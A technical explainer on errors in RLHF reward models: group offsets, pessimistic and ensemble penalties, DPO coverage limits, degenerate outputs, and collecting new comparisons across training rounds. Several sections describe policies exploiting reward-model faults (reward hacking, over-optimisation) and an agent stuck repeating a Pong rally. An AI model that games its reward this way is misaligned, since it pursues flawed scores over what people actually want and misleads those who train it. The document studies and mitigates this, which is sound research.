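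The figure of 0.1 comes from multiplying a probability of at least 0.26 that the single label misleads, a probability of at least 0.5 that the labels on examples behave as expected, and a loss of at least 1, which gives at least 0.13. The theorem is stated for any *n* above one, but a step in the proof needs *n* above 500. As the number of labels grows, the second probability approaches 1 and the expected loss approaches 0.27. The example depends on having only one comparison between long and short responses, however many other comparisons there are. If even 1% of all comparisons were between long and short responses, the plain estimator would also eventually find the best response.

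The pessimistic estimator's guarantee requires the comparisons to cover only the difference between the best policy's responses and the baseline. In the formula, the square root must stay bounded when π is the best policy. In the example, the best response differs from the baseline only in including an example, and nearly every comparison was about that difference.

Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty cannot give a useful guarantee under such a weak condition, because a small KL divergence still allows very large density ratios. They add that an earlier pessimistic method with this kind of guarantee requires too much computation for language models.

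The condition also shows how pessimism can lose reward. Suppose people liked long answers, so that the true weight on length was +1. The single linking comparison would then favour the long answer 73% of the time, but the penalty would still be 2.5 because there would still be only one label. The estimator would choose the short response with an example, which has a reward of 0.1, over the long one, which has a reward of 1.1. It would lose 1 unit of reward because the labels needed to justify choosing the long response were never collected.

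### Uncertainty relative to a baseline

Subtracting the baseline *v* from every response's features changes the penalty, but not which response scores highest under the plain estimate. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so comparing them gives no information about its weight. Without a baseline, the uncertainty for both responses grows without limit as κ shrinks, even when the labels determine the difference between them very well. Using the second response as the baseline cancels the shared feature.

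An offset between groups works the same way. Nobody can be uncertain about the reward of A1 on its own, because only its difference from some other response has any meaning. Take the six responses again, with unlimited labels within each group and none across. The choice of baseline then decides what a pessimistic policy does:

| Baseline | What the policy writes | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | A1 | 3 |
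| B2 | B1 | 0 |
| Average of all six | A1 and B1, half the time each | 1.5 |

With A2 as the baseline, the labels determine how A1 compares with it, and every B response carries a large penalty. With B2 as the baseline, the labels determine how B1 compares with it, and the A responses carry the large penalty. The estimator's choice then has a true reward of 0, which is still better than B2's −1. As long as the confidence region contains the true weights, the chosen policy is never worse than the baseline, because the baseline scores zero and a pessimistic score never overstates a policy's advantage over it.

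The last row is the most useful for a developer who doesn't know which group is better. Its baseline is the reference policy's average response. Any policy that writes more of one group than the reference policy does relies on a guess about the offset, so the estimator keeps the split at half and half and improves the responses only within each group. True reward rises from 0.5 to 1.5 whatever the offset is. The other 1.5 is lost because no comparison links the two groups.

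Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as a baseline, so that the labels cover as many differences from it as possible. If most responses in a dataset are B, following that suggestion gives the second row.

Their algorithm assumes fixed features, and they say it may not be directly usable with a neural network. A common substitute is to penalise unusual responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-N sampling. The method trains an extra function that gives low values to the policy's typical responses and high values to atypical ones, subtracts a multiple of that value from each learned reward, and keeps the response with the highest result. This should rule out a garbled response that happens to score well. But if labellers never compared short answers with long ones and the policy often writes both, both are typical, so the penalty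 does not remove the offset between their rewards.

### Penalising disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble of reward models can measure uncertainty with any network. In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* introduced three ways to combine the members' scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), or taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation). The study found that the last two, both pessimistic, reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions for best-of-N and PPO the same year, but also found that all members shared some faults, which the policy could still exploit.

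Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how the three rules are related. They imagine an adversary who may replace the ensemble's distribution of scores for a response with a worse one, but who pays *β* times the KL divergence between the two. The worst the adversary can do is reduce the reward to

r̃ = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) over the ensemble ).

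This approaches the mean score when *β* is very large and the lowest score when *β* is close to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *s*², it equals *m* − *s*²/(2*β*), which is the variance rule with its multiplier set to 1/(2*β*). Hahami and colleagues use the same *β* as in the policy's KL penalty for simplicity, but say the two could differ.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 5 and the other two give it 0.

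| *β* | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.44 |

At *β* = 0.5 the variance rule is too pessimistic, giving a lower reward than any of the ten models did. The estimated variance is also unreliable in small ensembles, with a typical relative error of 71% for five members. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default, because the exact formula also depends on the finer shape of the distribution, and a handful of scores is too few to estimate that. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule trains the better policy.

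The table also shows the penalty's drawback. If the eight models are right and the response deserves a 5, the policy receives a reward of only 1.58 at *β* = 1. Reward models disagree about unfamiliar kinds of response, so the penalty is as large for a good one as for a bad one.

Ensembles also need a baseline, because each member may add its own constant to all its rewards for a prompt. If one member's constant is 10 lower than the others', that member nearly always gives the lowest score, and the worst-case rule reduces the ensemble to that single model. Subtracting each member's reward for the same baseline response removes these constants. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that putting all members on a common scale doesn't remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt.

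### Errors that all members share

How much an ensemble can help depends on how independent its members' errors are. If *J* members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

members with uncorrelated errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five reward models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them is worth more than two.

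The paper also bounds the expected loss in true reward, relative to the best of the *N* responses, when best-of-N sampling uses the ensemble's average score. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the loss is at most 2√(2*V* log *N*), where *V* is the variance of the averaged error. When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, *V* can't fall below half its value for a single model, so even an unlimited ensemble lowers the bound by only 29%.

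Disagreement between ensemble members does not measure the error they share. If every member overrates a response by *h*, the scores are the same as they would be if the response were better by *h* and the members had no shared error. No calculation on the scores can separate these two cases, so a developer needs something from outside the ensemble, such as new labels or a program that checks the answer.

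The example with padded long answers shows how this makes the penalty fail. The two reward models differed only in their starting weights on length, 0.5 and −0.5. They scored B1 above A1 by 3.5 and 2.5, although the true margin is −3. With A1 as the baseline, the worst-case rule still puts B1 ahead by 2.5. The variance rule with *β* = 1 subtracts only 0.25 from the mean of 3. To move B1 below A1, the developer would have to multiply the variance by more than 6, which would also suppress many good responses.

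According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members started from separately pretrained base models than when they differed only in reward-model training. This requires pretraining or obtaining several base models and running all of them during optimisation. Designs that need less compute share one base model and vary only a small part of it. *UMM-RM* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that ensembles built with LoRA, which trains small additions throughout the network, were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles that varied only the last layer. Hahami and colleagues also report that the worst-case rule can do worse than the plain mean when the ensemble is small or its members are closely correlated.

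### Training on the pairs without a reward model

The best-known direct alignment algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the formula for the best KL-penalised policy in reverse, and treats

β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

as the reward of a response, where π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference policy. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss for the policy itself. DPO is cheaper than reinforcement learning because it never samples from the policy during training. It might also seem safer, since the policy trains only on labelled responses.

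Song and colleagues show that it needs better coverage, not worse. They define two conditions:

- **Global coverage** holds if there is a number *C* such that no policy whatsoever makes any response more than *C* times likelier than the reference policy does.
- **Local coverage** asks for the same only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

Global coverage is unachievable in practice for a language model, because a single response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the reference policy makes *C* at least 10³⁰. Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage, while RLHF needs only local coverage.

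A case with three responses shows why. The reference policy writes *y₁* half the time and *y₂* the other half, so it never writes *y₃*. Labellers like *y₁* and *y₂* equally, so both have a true reward of 0, and the reference policy is already the best one. Let *β* be 0.1.

1. Every labelled pair consists of *y₁* and *y₂*, because those are the only responses the reference policy produces.
2. Suppose training leaves both with a DPO reward of −0.1 instead of 0. The error is small, and the margin between them is exactly right, so the loss is as low as it can be.
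3. A DPO reward of −0.1 means that the policy has multiplied the response's probability by *e⁻¹*. Each response now has a probability of 18%.
4. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the remaining 63% goes to *y₃*, which no labeller has ever seen.

The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, but only because the example gives *y₃* zero probability under that policy. A real language model gives every response some probability, yet the divergence could still be large. If the reference policy wrote *y₃* once in a trillion attempts, it would be 16.8. Nothing in the pairs stops the drop at −0.1, either. At −0.3 the loss is the same and *y₃* gets 95% of the probability.

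RLHF avoids this because it samples from the policy during training. When the policy starts to write *y₃*, those samples raise the measured KL divergence, and the penalty lowers the probability of *y₃*. DPO was derived from the same penalty but applies it only to the responses in the dataset. RLHF could still fail if the reward model gave *y₃* a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty. Song and colleagues rule this out by assuming a limit on learned rewards, which is reasonable because developers usually clip or normalise them.

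Neither guarantee helps with disjoint groups. In the six-response example, even global coverage holds, with *C* = 6, because the reference policy gives each response a probability of one sixth. But Song and colleagues assume that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the reference policy, which would produce cross pairs. With only within-group pairs, DPO's loss determines the relative probabilities of A1, A2 and A3, and those of B1, B2 and B3, but not how probability is split between the two groups.

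### Adding the penalty back

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on responses that the current policy generates. These responses need no labels or reward model. The researchers tested HyPO on summarising Reddit posts with two sizes of Pythia, an openly released language model, and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

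| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The reduction in KL divergence is much larger than the variation between the three training runs. The smaller model's 4-point gain in win rate is less certain, because the standard deviation is about 2.5 points for each method. In a test on general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 28.4% but lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75. HyPO raised the win rate to 30.7% and kept the MT-Bench score at 8.09. The extra restraint did not reduce the improvement in this test, and its only drawback was the computing time needed for sampling. Song and colleagues acknowledge that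 PPO still has a higher win rate on the summaries.

For disjoint groups, HyPO behaves rather like the pessimistic policy with an average baseline. The labels don't determine the split between A and B, so the KL penalty does, and the divergence is smallest at the reference policy's split. With *β* = 1 and a light penalty, the result is half A and half B, with an average true reward of 1.08, compared with 2.43 from a correct reward model and −0.28 from one with an offset of 6. With a separate reward model, the network's estimate of the offset outweighs the penalty. This comparison assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted freely, whereas a real network would also generalise between the groups.

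### Better ranking, worse text

A developer who uses a direct method can be misled by how well the policy ranks held-out pairs, even though the loss trains that ranking. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2 on UltraFeedback 17 times with different losses and settings. They used two public reward models to compare each run's responses to 300 held-out prompts with those of the untrained base model. When a run ranked held-out responses better, the reward models tended to prefer its responses to the base model's less often (rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79).

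The mechanism resembles the one in the three-response example. The loss depends on the difference between the two responses' scores, so training can lower both probabilities while barely changing the loss. Li and colleagues traced this to a shift in the network's final hidden features that is nearly identical for preferred and rejected responses. In four runs that collapsed, the shift alone lowered the log-probability of both responses by 15 to 65 per token but changed the margin between them by less than 3. The lost probability has to go to other tokens. In the worst runs, most of it went to one token, which the policy then repeated endlessly. One such policy, trained on ranked descriptions of driving decisions, picked the best response in 99.5% of unseen lists, but almost all of its own output was a single repeated token.

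The losses differ in how large the margin must be before training stops increasing it. SimPO, included in the table, is similar to DPO but averages the log-probability over a response's tokens and uses no reference policy. The table marks the runs with three times the usual training.

| Loss | Margin demanded per token | Degenerate responses | Preferred to the base model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 99% | 25% |
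| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, three times as long | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, three times as long | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

Ordinary DPO therefore held up well, and the result is no reason to avoid it. Summing the log-probabilities over the whole response helped, because DPO then needs only a small margin on each token. The reference policy does not explain why DPO held up, since adding a reference policy to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse.

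The negative correlation comes from runs that the researchers chose, several of which used settings well beyond normal, so it doesn't imply that better ranking always means worse text. Most settings had only one training run. SimPO did much better when it started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The reward models then preferred its responses 63% of the time, though this fell to 34% after three times as much training. A fall in the probability of both responses isn't always a fault. Song and colleagues point out that if the best response is missing from the dataset, its probability can rise only if the probability of other responses falls.

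Restraining optimisation did little harm to performance in these experiments. Adding an ordinary imitation term, which rewards the policy for reproducing the preferred response, gave a win rate of 64%. Adding penalties on the shared shift as well gave 65%, about the same as DPO. On the driving data, three of the four models with these penalties ranked held-out pairs with accuracy within 2 percentage points of comparable runs without them. However, the judges were also reward models, and their training comparisons may have included few responses as strange as these.

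## Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

The restraints in the previous section keep the policy near responses that labellers have already compared. A developer can instead let the policy move and then collect labels where it has gone:

1. Optimise the policy against the current reward model for a limited time.
2. Sample responses from the new policy.
3. Ask labellers to compare them.
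4. Retrain the reward model with the new comparisons and return to step 1.

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) calls this online iterative RLHF. The comparisons in step 3 are on-policy, meaning both responses come from the policy currently being trained.

The loop works because optimisation changes which pairs are sampled. Suppose the starting policy writes a B response once in 1,000 attempts. Only about 20 of 10,000 sampled pairs then compare a B response with an A response. If the reward model overrates group B and optimisation raises its share to one half, the next 10,000 pairs include about 5,000 such comparisons, enough to correct the error that made B common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives a related reason for relabelling. The first reward model learns from the starting policy's responses, which mostly have low rewards, so its high scores can become unreliable as training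 progresses.

### From Atari games to weekly retraining

Christiano and colleagues trained the agent and the reward model at the same time, fitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. As a check, they also trained agents using only comparisons gathered at the start. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes avoided losing points but never scored, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The situations an agent encounters change as it learns, and the early comparisons had taught the reward model only part of the true reward.

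In the full method, the number of labels per training step fell in inverse proportion to the number of steps already taken. An agent therefore received about as many labels between steps one million and two million as between two million and four million.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) applied the loop to a chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They began with 44,000 comparisons of how helpful an early model's responses were, then added 52,000 from best-of-N sampling, usually with *N* = 16. Another 22,000 came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which they updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. In each round, they trained a new reward model on the old and new comparisons together, then trained a new policy against it.

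To separate the effect of newer responses from that of more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings. One used the 44,000 early comparisons, and the other used about 15,000 each from the early comparisons, best-of-N sampling and the weekly loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports labelling better responses, but because the newer comparisons came from both best-of-N sampling and the weekly loop, the test doesn't establish how much of the gain depended on reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that their labellers probably improved during the project.

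According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta's developers retrained Llama 2 at a similar pace. They started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training mix throughout.

More recent training reports describe using rubrics instead to score new responses to open-ended tasks. Baldo and colleagues cite the reports on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, both from 2025, and on their 2026 successors as examples. A language model can apply a rubric to a new policy's responses immediately, so the developer doesn't have to wait for labellers. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. The 2026 experiments described below also use models in place of human labellers, which makes each round cheap but passes on those models' errors.

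### How coverage improves from round to round

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why each round of DPO can make the next one more informative. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, an annotator labels the pairs, and DPO fits the policy to the new batch alone.

The target is the best KL-penalised policy under the true reward. The study measures coverage by comparing how much the features of responses vary under the target and under the policy that supplied the pairs. A coverage number of 100 means that some combination of features has 100 times as much variance under the target. A lower number is better, and 1 means that every combination varies at least as much in the sampled pairs as in the target's responses.

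Let *r* be the distance between the current policy's feature weights and the target's, and let *C(r)* be the worst coverage number of any policy within that distance. After one round with *n* labels, with high probability,

(new distance)² ≤ a · C(r), where a is roughly proportional to 1/n.

A policy closer to the target produces pairs with better coverage, which bring the next policy closer still. Suppose *C(r)* = e^r, the starting distance is 4, and the batches are large enough that *a* = 0.05.

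| Rounds completed | Limit on the distance | Coverage number for the next batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 55 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.3 |

If all four batches came from the starting policy, the same formula would give a limit of 0.83. Reaching 0.26 that way would take 41 batches. By the fourth round, the coverage number is almost 1, so batch size limits progress and further rounds of the same size add little.

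Batches also have a minimum useful size. With a tenth as many labels per round, the limit on the policy's distance from the target after the first round would be 5.2, which is greater than its starting distance, and the guarantee would not apply.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with no mistakes by the annotator beyond the randomness of that model.
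- Each policy multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by *e* raised to a weighted sum of fixed features, and some choice of weights within a known limit *R* gives the target exactly.
- Every combination of features varies among the target's responses.
- Coverage worsens smoothly with distance. For example, the square root of *C(r)* may be a convex function, one whose slope never falls.
- Every batch exceeds a threshold proportional to *C(R)*.

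Under these assumptions, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. To bring the distance below *ε*, on-policy training needs on the order of

max{ R²/ε², C(R) · log(R/ε) }

labels in total, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. In the worst case, a method that samples only from the starting policy needs on the order of *C(R)/ε²*. For *C(R)* = 1,000, *R* = 7 and *ε* = 0.1, that is 4,900 against 100,000. These figures indicate a ratio and can't serve as a budget. The constant in the proof is about 2,800 before the factors for the number of features and their variance.

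The experimental results are in the direction the theory predicts. Kim, Yun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using labels from a reward model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the policy scored 32.0% before this training. REBEL, a related method, fits the policy to differences between a reward model's scores.

| Round | DPO | REBEL | REBEL with correction |
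|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8% | 40.8% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 43.0% | 42.2% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| 4 | – | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| 5 | – | 42.9% | 44.1% |

DPO reached 41.3% when trained for three passes over the same data instead of on new responses each round. The on-policy runs therefore had more labels as well as newer responses. Bai and colleagues' comparison used equal numbers of labels, so it is better evidence that the source of the responses matters.

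REBEL's decline after the third round is small, but Kim, Yun and colleagues had predicted it. Ordinary REBEL measures each round's KL penalty from the previous round's policy, so the effect of the reward accumulates. With *β* = 1, if one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 after one round and 20 after three, even if the reward model never changes. Eventually the policy would write only the highest-scoring response. The correction subtracts part of the change that earlier rounds made. A developer can also measure the penalty from the starting policy in every round, as DPO does here.

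### Gaps between the rounds

The offset argument implies a fault in the loop that none of these experiments tests. Suppose the starting policy writes only the A responses from the six-response example, so labellers compare A1, A2 and A3 with one another. If the reward model overrates group B, optimisation moves the policy to B, and labellers compare B1, B2 and B3 in the second round. Together, the two rounds contain the same within-group comparisons as the earlier example. They still don't determine the offset between A and B, so the reward model can keep scoring B above A however many B pairs labellers compare in later rounds.

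Training on all the old comparisons doesn't link the new responses to the old ones, so how the reward model ranks them against each other still depends on how the network generalises.

The theorem's assumptions rule out the problem. Under them, no policy can make a response more than *e*^(2*R*) times rarer than it was at the start, so old kinds of response never disappear completely. The feature weights also stay the same in every round.

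Real policies may also overlap, and even a little overlap helps a lot. If the second policy still writes an A response 1% of the time, 198 of 10,000 pairs compare an A response with a B response. If the better response wins 73% of these comparisons, the estimated offset has a standard error of 0.16. But if the offset differs among 20 kinds of prompt, each kind has only about 10 of these comparisons, and the standard error for each offset is 0.71.

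On-policy pairs also become less useful for correcting a habit as the policy adopts it. When 60% of replies contain an apology, 48% of pairs compare a reply that has one with a reply that doesn't. At 99%, only 2% of pairs do, and at 100% labellers can no longer express a preference for replies without an apology. A developer should therefore collect new comparisons while both behaviours are still common.

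The way Bai and colleagues collected data reduced this risk. They often deployed several policies at once, including snapshots from different rounds, and a crowdworker could be shown two responses from different models. They did this to monitor progress and to counter the loss of variety that reinforcement learning causes, but such pairs also link the rounds. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), every pair contains one response from each of two policies, both updated on all the data so far. This links the two current policies but doesn't guarantee a link to earlier rounds.

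*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy against a different kind of opponent, a geometric mixture of the current and the initial policy. A pairwise preference model compares the policy's responses with the mixture's. The mixture is formed by multiplying powers of the two policies' probabilities and rescaling the result, which favours responses that are reasonably probable under both policies. The paper uses the mixture for optimisation, but a developer could also use it to generate intermediate responses for labelling when the old and the new policy have become very different.

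### Splitting a budget of 10,000 labels

The direct remedy is to carry some old responses into every new round. The dataset already contains them, so the developer only has to sample new responses to the same prompts. One possible split of 10,000 labels is:

| Pairs | Labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses from the current policy | 6,500 | Differences that the next optimisation will rely on |
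| Current policy and previous round | 2,000 | Distance to the nearest earlier group |
| Current policy and starting policy | 1,000 | Check on errors that build up over several rounds |
| Held out, half within the current policy and half across rounds | 500 | Test of the retrained reward model |

If the new response wins 73% of the 2,000 comparisons with the previous round, a single offset estimated from all of them has a standard error of 0.05. If the comparisons are split evenly over 20 kinds of prompt, with a separate offset for each, each offset is estimated from 100 labels and has a standard error of 0.23.

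Comparisons with the starting policy matter more as rounds accumulate. If each round were linked only to the one before it, the errors would add up. With a standard error of 0.23 per link, the distance between the first and sixth rounds would have a standard error of 0.51. Adding 50 direct comparisons for that kind of prompt, in which the new response wins 88% of the time, would reduce this to 0.33.

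Taking 3,500 labels away from current pairs raises the standard error of the differences within the current policy by at most 24%. The actual increase is smaller, because comparing two new responses with the same old one also gives information about how the new ones compare with each other. If the policy still often writes the old kinds of response, the developer can move some linking labels back to current pairs.

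As with other links, a comparison between an old response and a new one is most informative when the two are close in reward, so the developer should choose old responses that won their earlier comparisons and keep near-ties in the data. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which crowdworkers expressed only the weakest preference, which would remove many of the most informative links.

### How often to relabel, what to keep and when to stop

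Frequent rounds keep successive policies similar, but each round requires new labels and more training. *RLHF Deciphered* describes the process as effective but expensive and time-consuming. Kim, Yun and colleagues' analysis supports using a few substantial batches rather than many tiny ones. If coverage improves fast enough, the largest batches in their analysis come at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the developer wants precision.

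A developer could also pause training to collect new comparisons when two reward models start to disagree. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one model while scoring it with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. The two models can share errors, though, so their scores may diverge only after new labels were already needed.

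Keeping all the old comparisons helps preserve what the reward model has learned about responses that the policy may return to, but the new comparisons can then have little weight. If 10,000 new comparisons are added to 1.5 million older ones, they get 0.7% of the weight in the average loss. The developer can count each new comparison several times, but this increases the risk that the reward model will fit noise in the new labels.

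If no set of scores fits people's preferences, the best-fitting reward depends on which pairs are compared and how often, as in the earlier example of labellers with circular majorities. A new round of comparisons can therefore change the reward of an old response even if nobody's preferences have changed.

New rounds of comparisons also have to cover every kind of prompt on which the policy is changing. Bai and colleagues' weekly data contained no comparisons about harmlessness. In the earlier harmlessness data, crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of each pair, and the conversation continued from that response. After the first turn, the data rarely contained a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. At an earlier stage, many policies had recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that labellers should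 choose the best response rather than the more harmful one.

The linking comparisons can also help the developer decide when to stop. With 2,000 labels between the current and the previous policy, the measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a true win rate of 52.5% would usually be distinguishable from no improvement. If the win rate stays near 50% for two rounds, more optimisation of the same kind is probably not worth doing. If it falls below 50%, the developer should go back to the earlier policy.

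Falling accuracy on new pairs is a less reliable reason to stop. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74% accurate on the earliest kind of comparison, 70% on those from best-of-N sampling and 67% on those from the weekly loop. They attribute the decline to better responses being harder to tell apart. A developer can check whether the errors come from the labels or the reward model by having several people label the same new pairs. If these people disagree with each other about as often as the reward model's predictions differ from their labels, retraining the model is unlikely to help much.

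### Updates without new human labels

Two methods from 2026 adapt the reward during training without asking anyone for another comparison. One of them, R2M by Huang and colleagues, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden features, which change as the policy learns. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of the current responses to each prompt and treats them as preferred and rejected. It then trains a small added module and the reward model's last layer on these pairs, with an extra term that spreads the scores further apart. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, which keeps the added computation low.

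Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another. The table compares R2M with a fixed reward model and with a version that trains only the last layer on such pairs, without the policy's features. Chat results are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and summarization results are plain win rates.

| Task and policy | Fixed reward model | Last layer only | R2M |
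|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 23.2% | 24.8% |
| Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.4% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 75.3% | 66.9% | 81.6% |

The policy's features therefore seem to contain useful information about preferences. The last-layer version did worse than a fixed reward model on summaries, so training on a reward model's own rankings isn't inherently safe.

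These rankings can't correct an offset between groups. With 6 added to every B reward in the six-response example, B1 has the highest score and A3 the lowest, so the method would treat B1 as preferred, even though labellers would choose A3 73% of the time. The reward model already gives B1 a lead of 5, and training on this pair would widen it. The hidden features might happen to push the rewards the other way, but the pair provides no evidence that they should.

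Baldo and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and subtract penalties from its score. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes at most one new penalty. Another language model checks every response against the current penalties, and each match lowers the score by 0.5. The method drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it any more.

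The penalties raised the final benchmark score from 3.37 to 3.80 in counselling and from 54.8 to 60.5 in story writing. Both policies also reached higher peaks with penalties, so the method did more than prevent a decline. The penalties can also deal with habits that are harmful only when common, such as opening replies with "Okay".

The penalties still depend on what a language model flags as undesirable, and it can't identify a habit before the policy has shown it. The developer also chooses the size of each penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a penalty of 0.5 lowers a response's predicted chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to 38%, however much labellers would mind the habit. In the six-response example, the reward model with the offset scores B1 above A1 by 3, and one such penalty on long answers would reduce that lead to 2.5.

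Baldo and colleagues' attempt to turn the penalties into training data, described earlier, had a similar limit. In each of the 15,000 extra pairs, the preferred response triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected response triggered at least one penalty. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by only about 0.1 percentage points. The new pairs could teach the reward model about the listed habits, but the preferred responses were still chosen partly by its old scores. If the original reward model had overrated a habit that was not on the list, the preferred responses could have contained that habit too, with no human label to correct the error.
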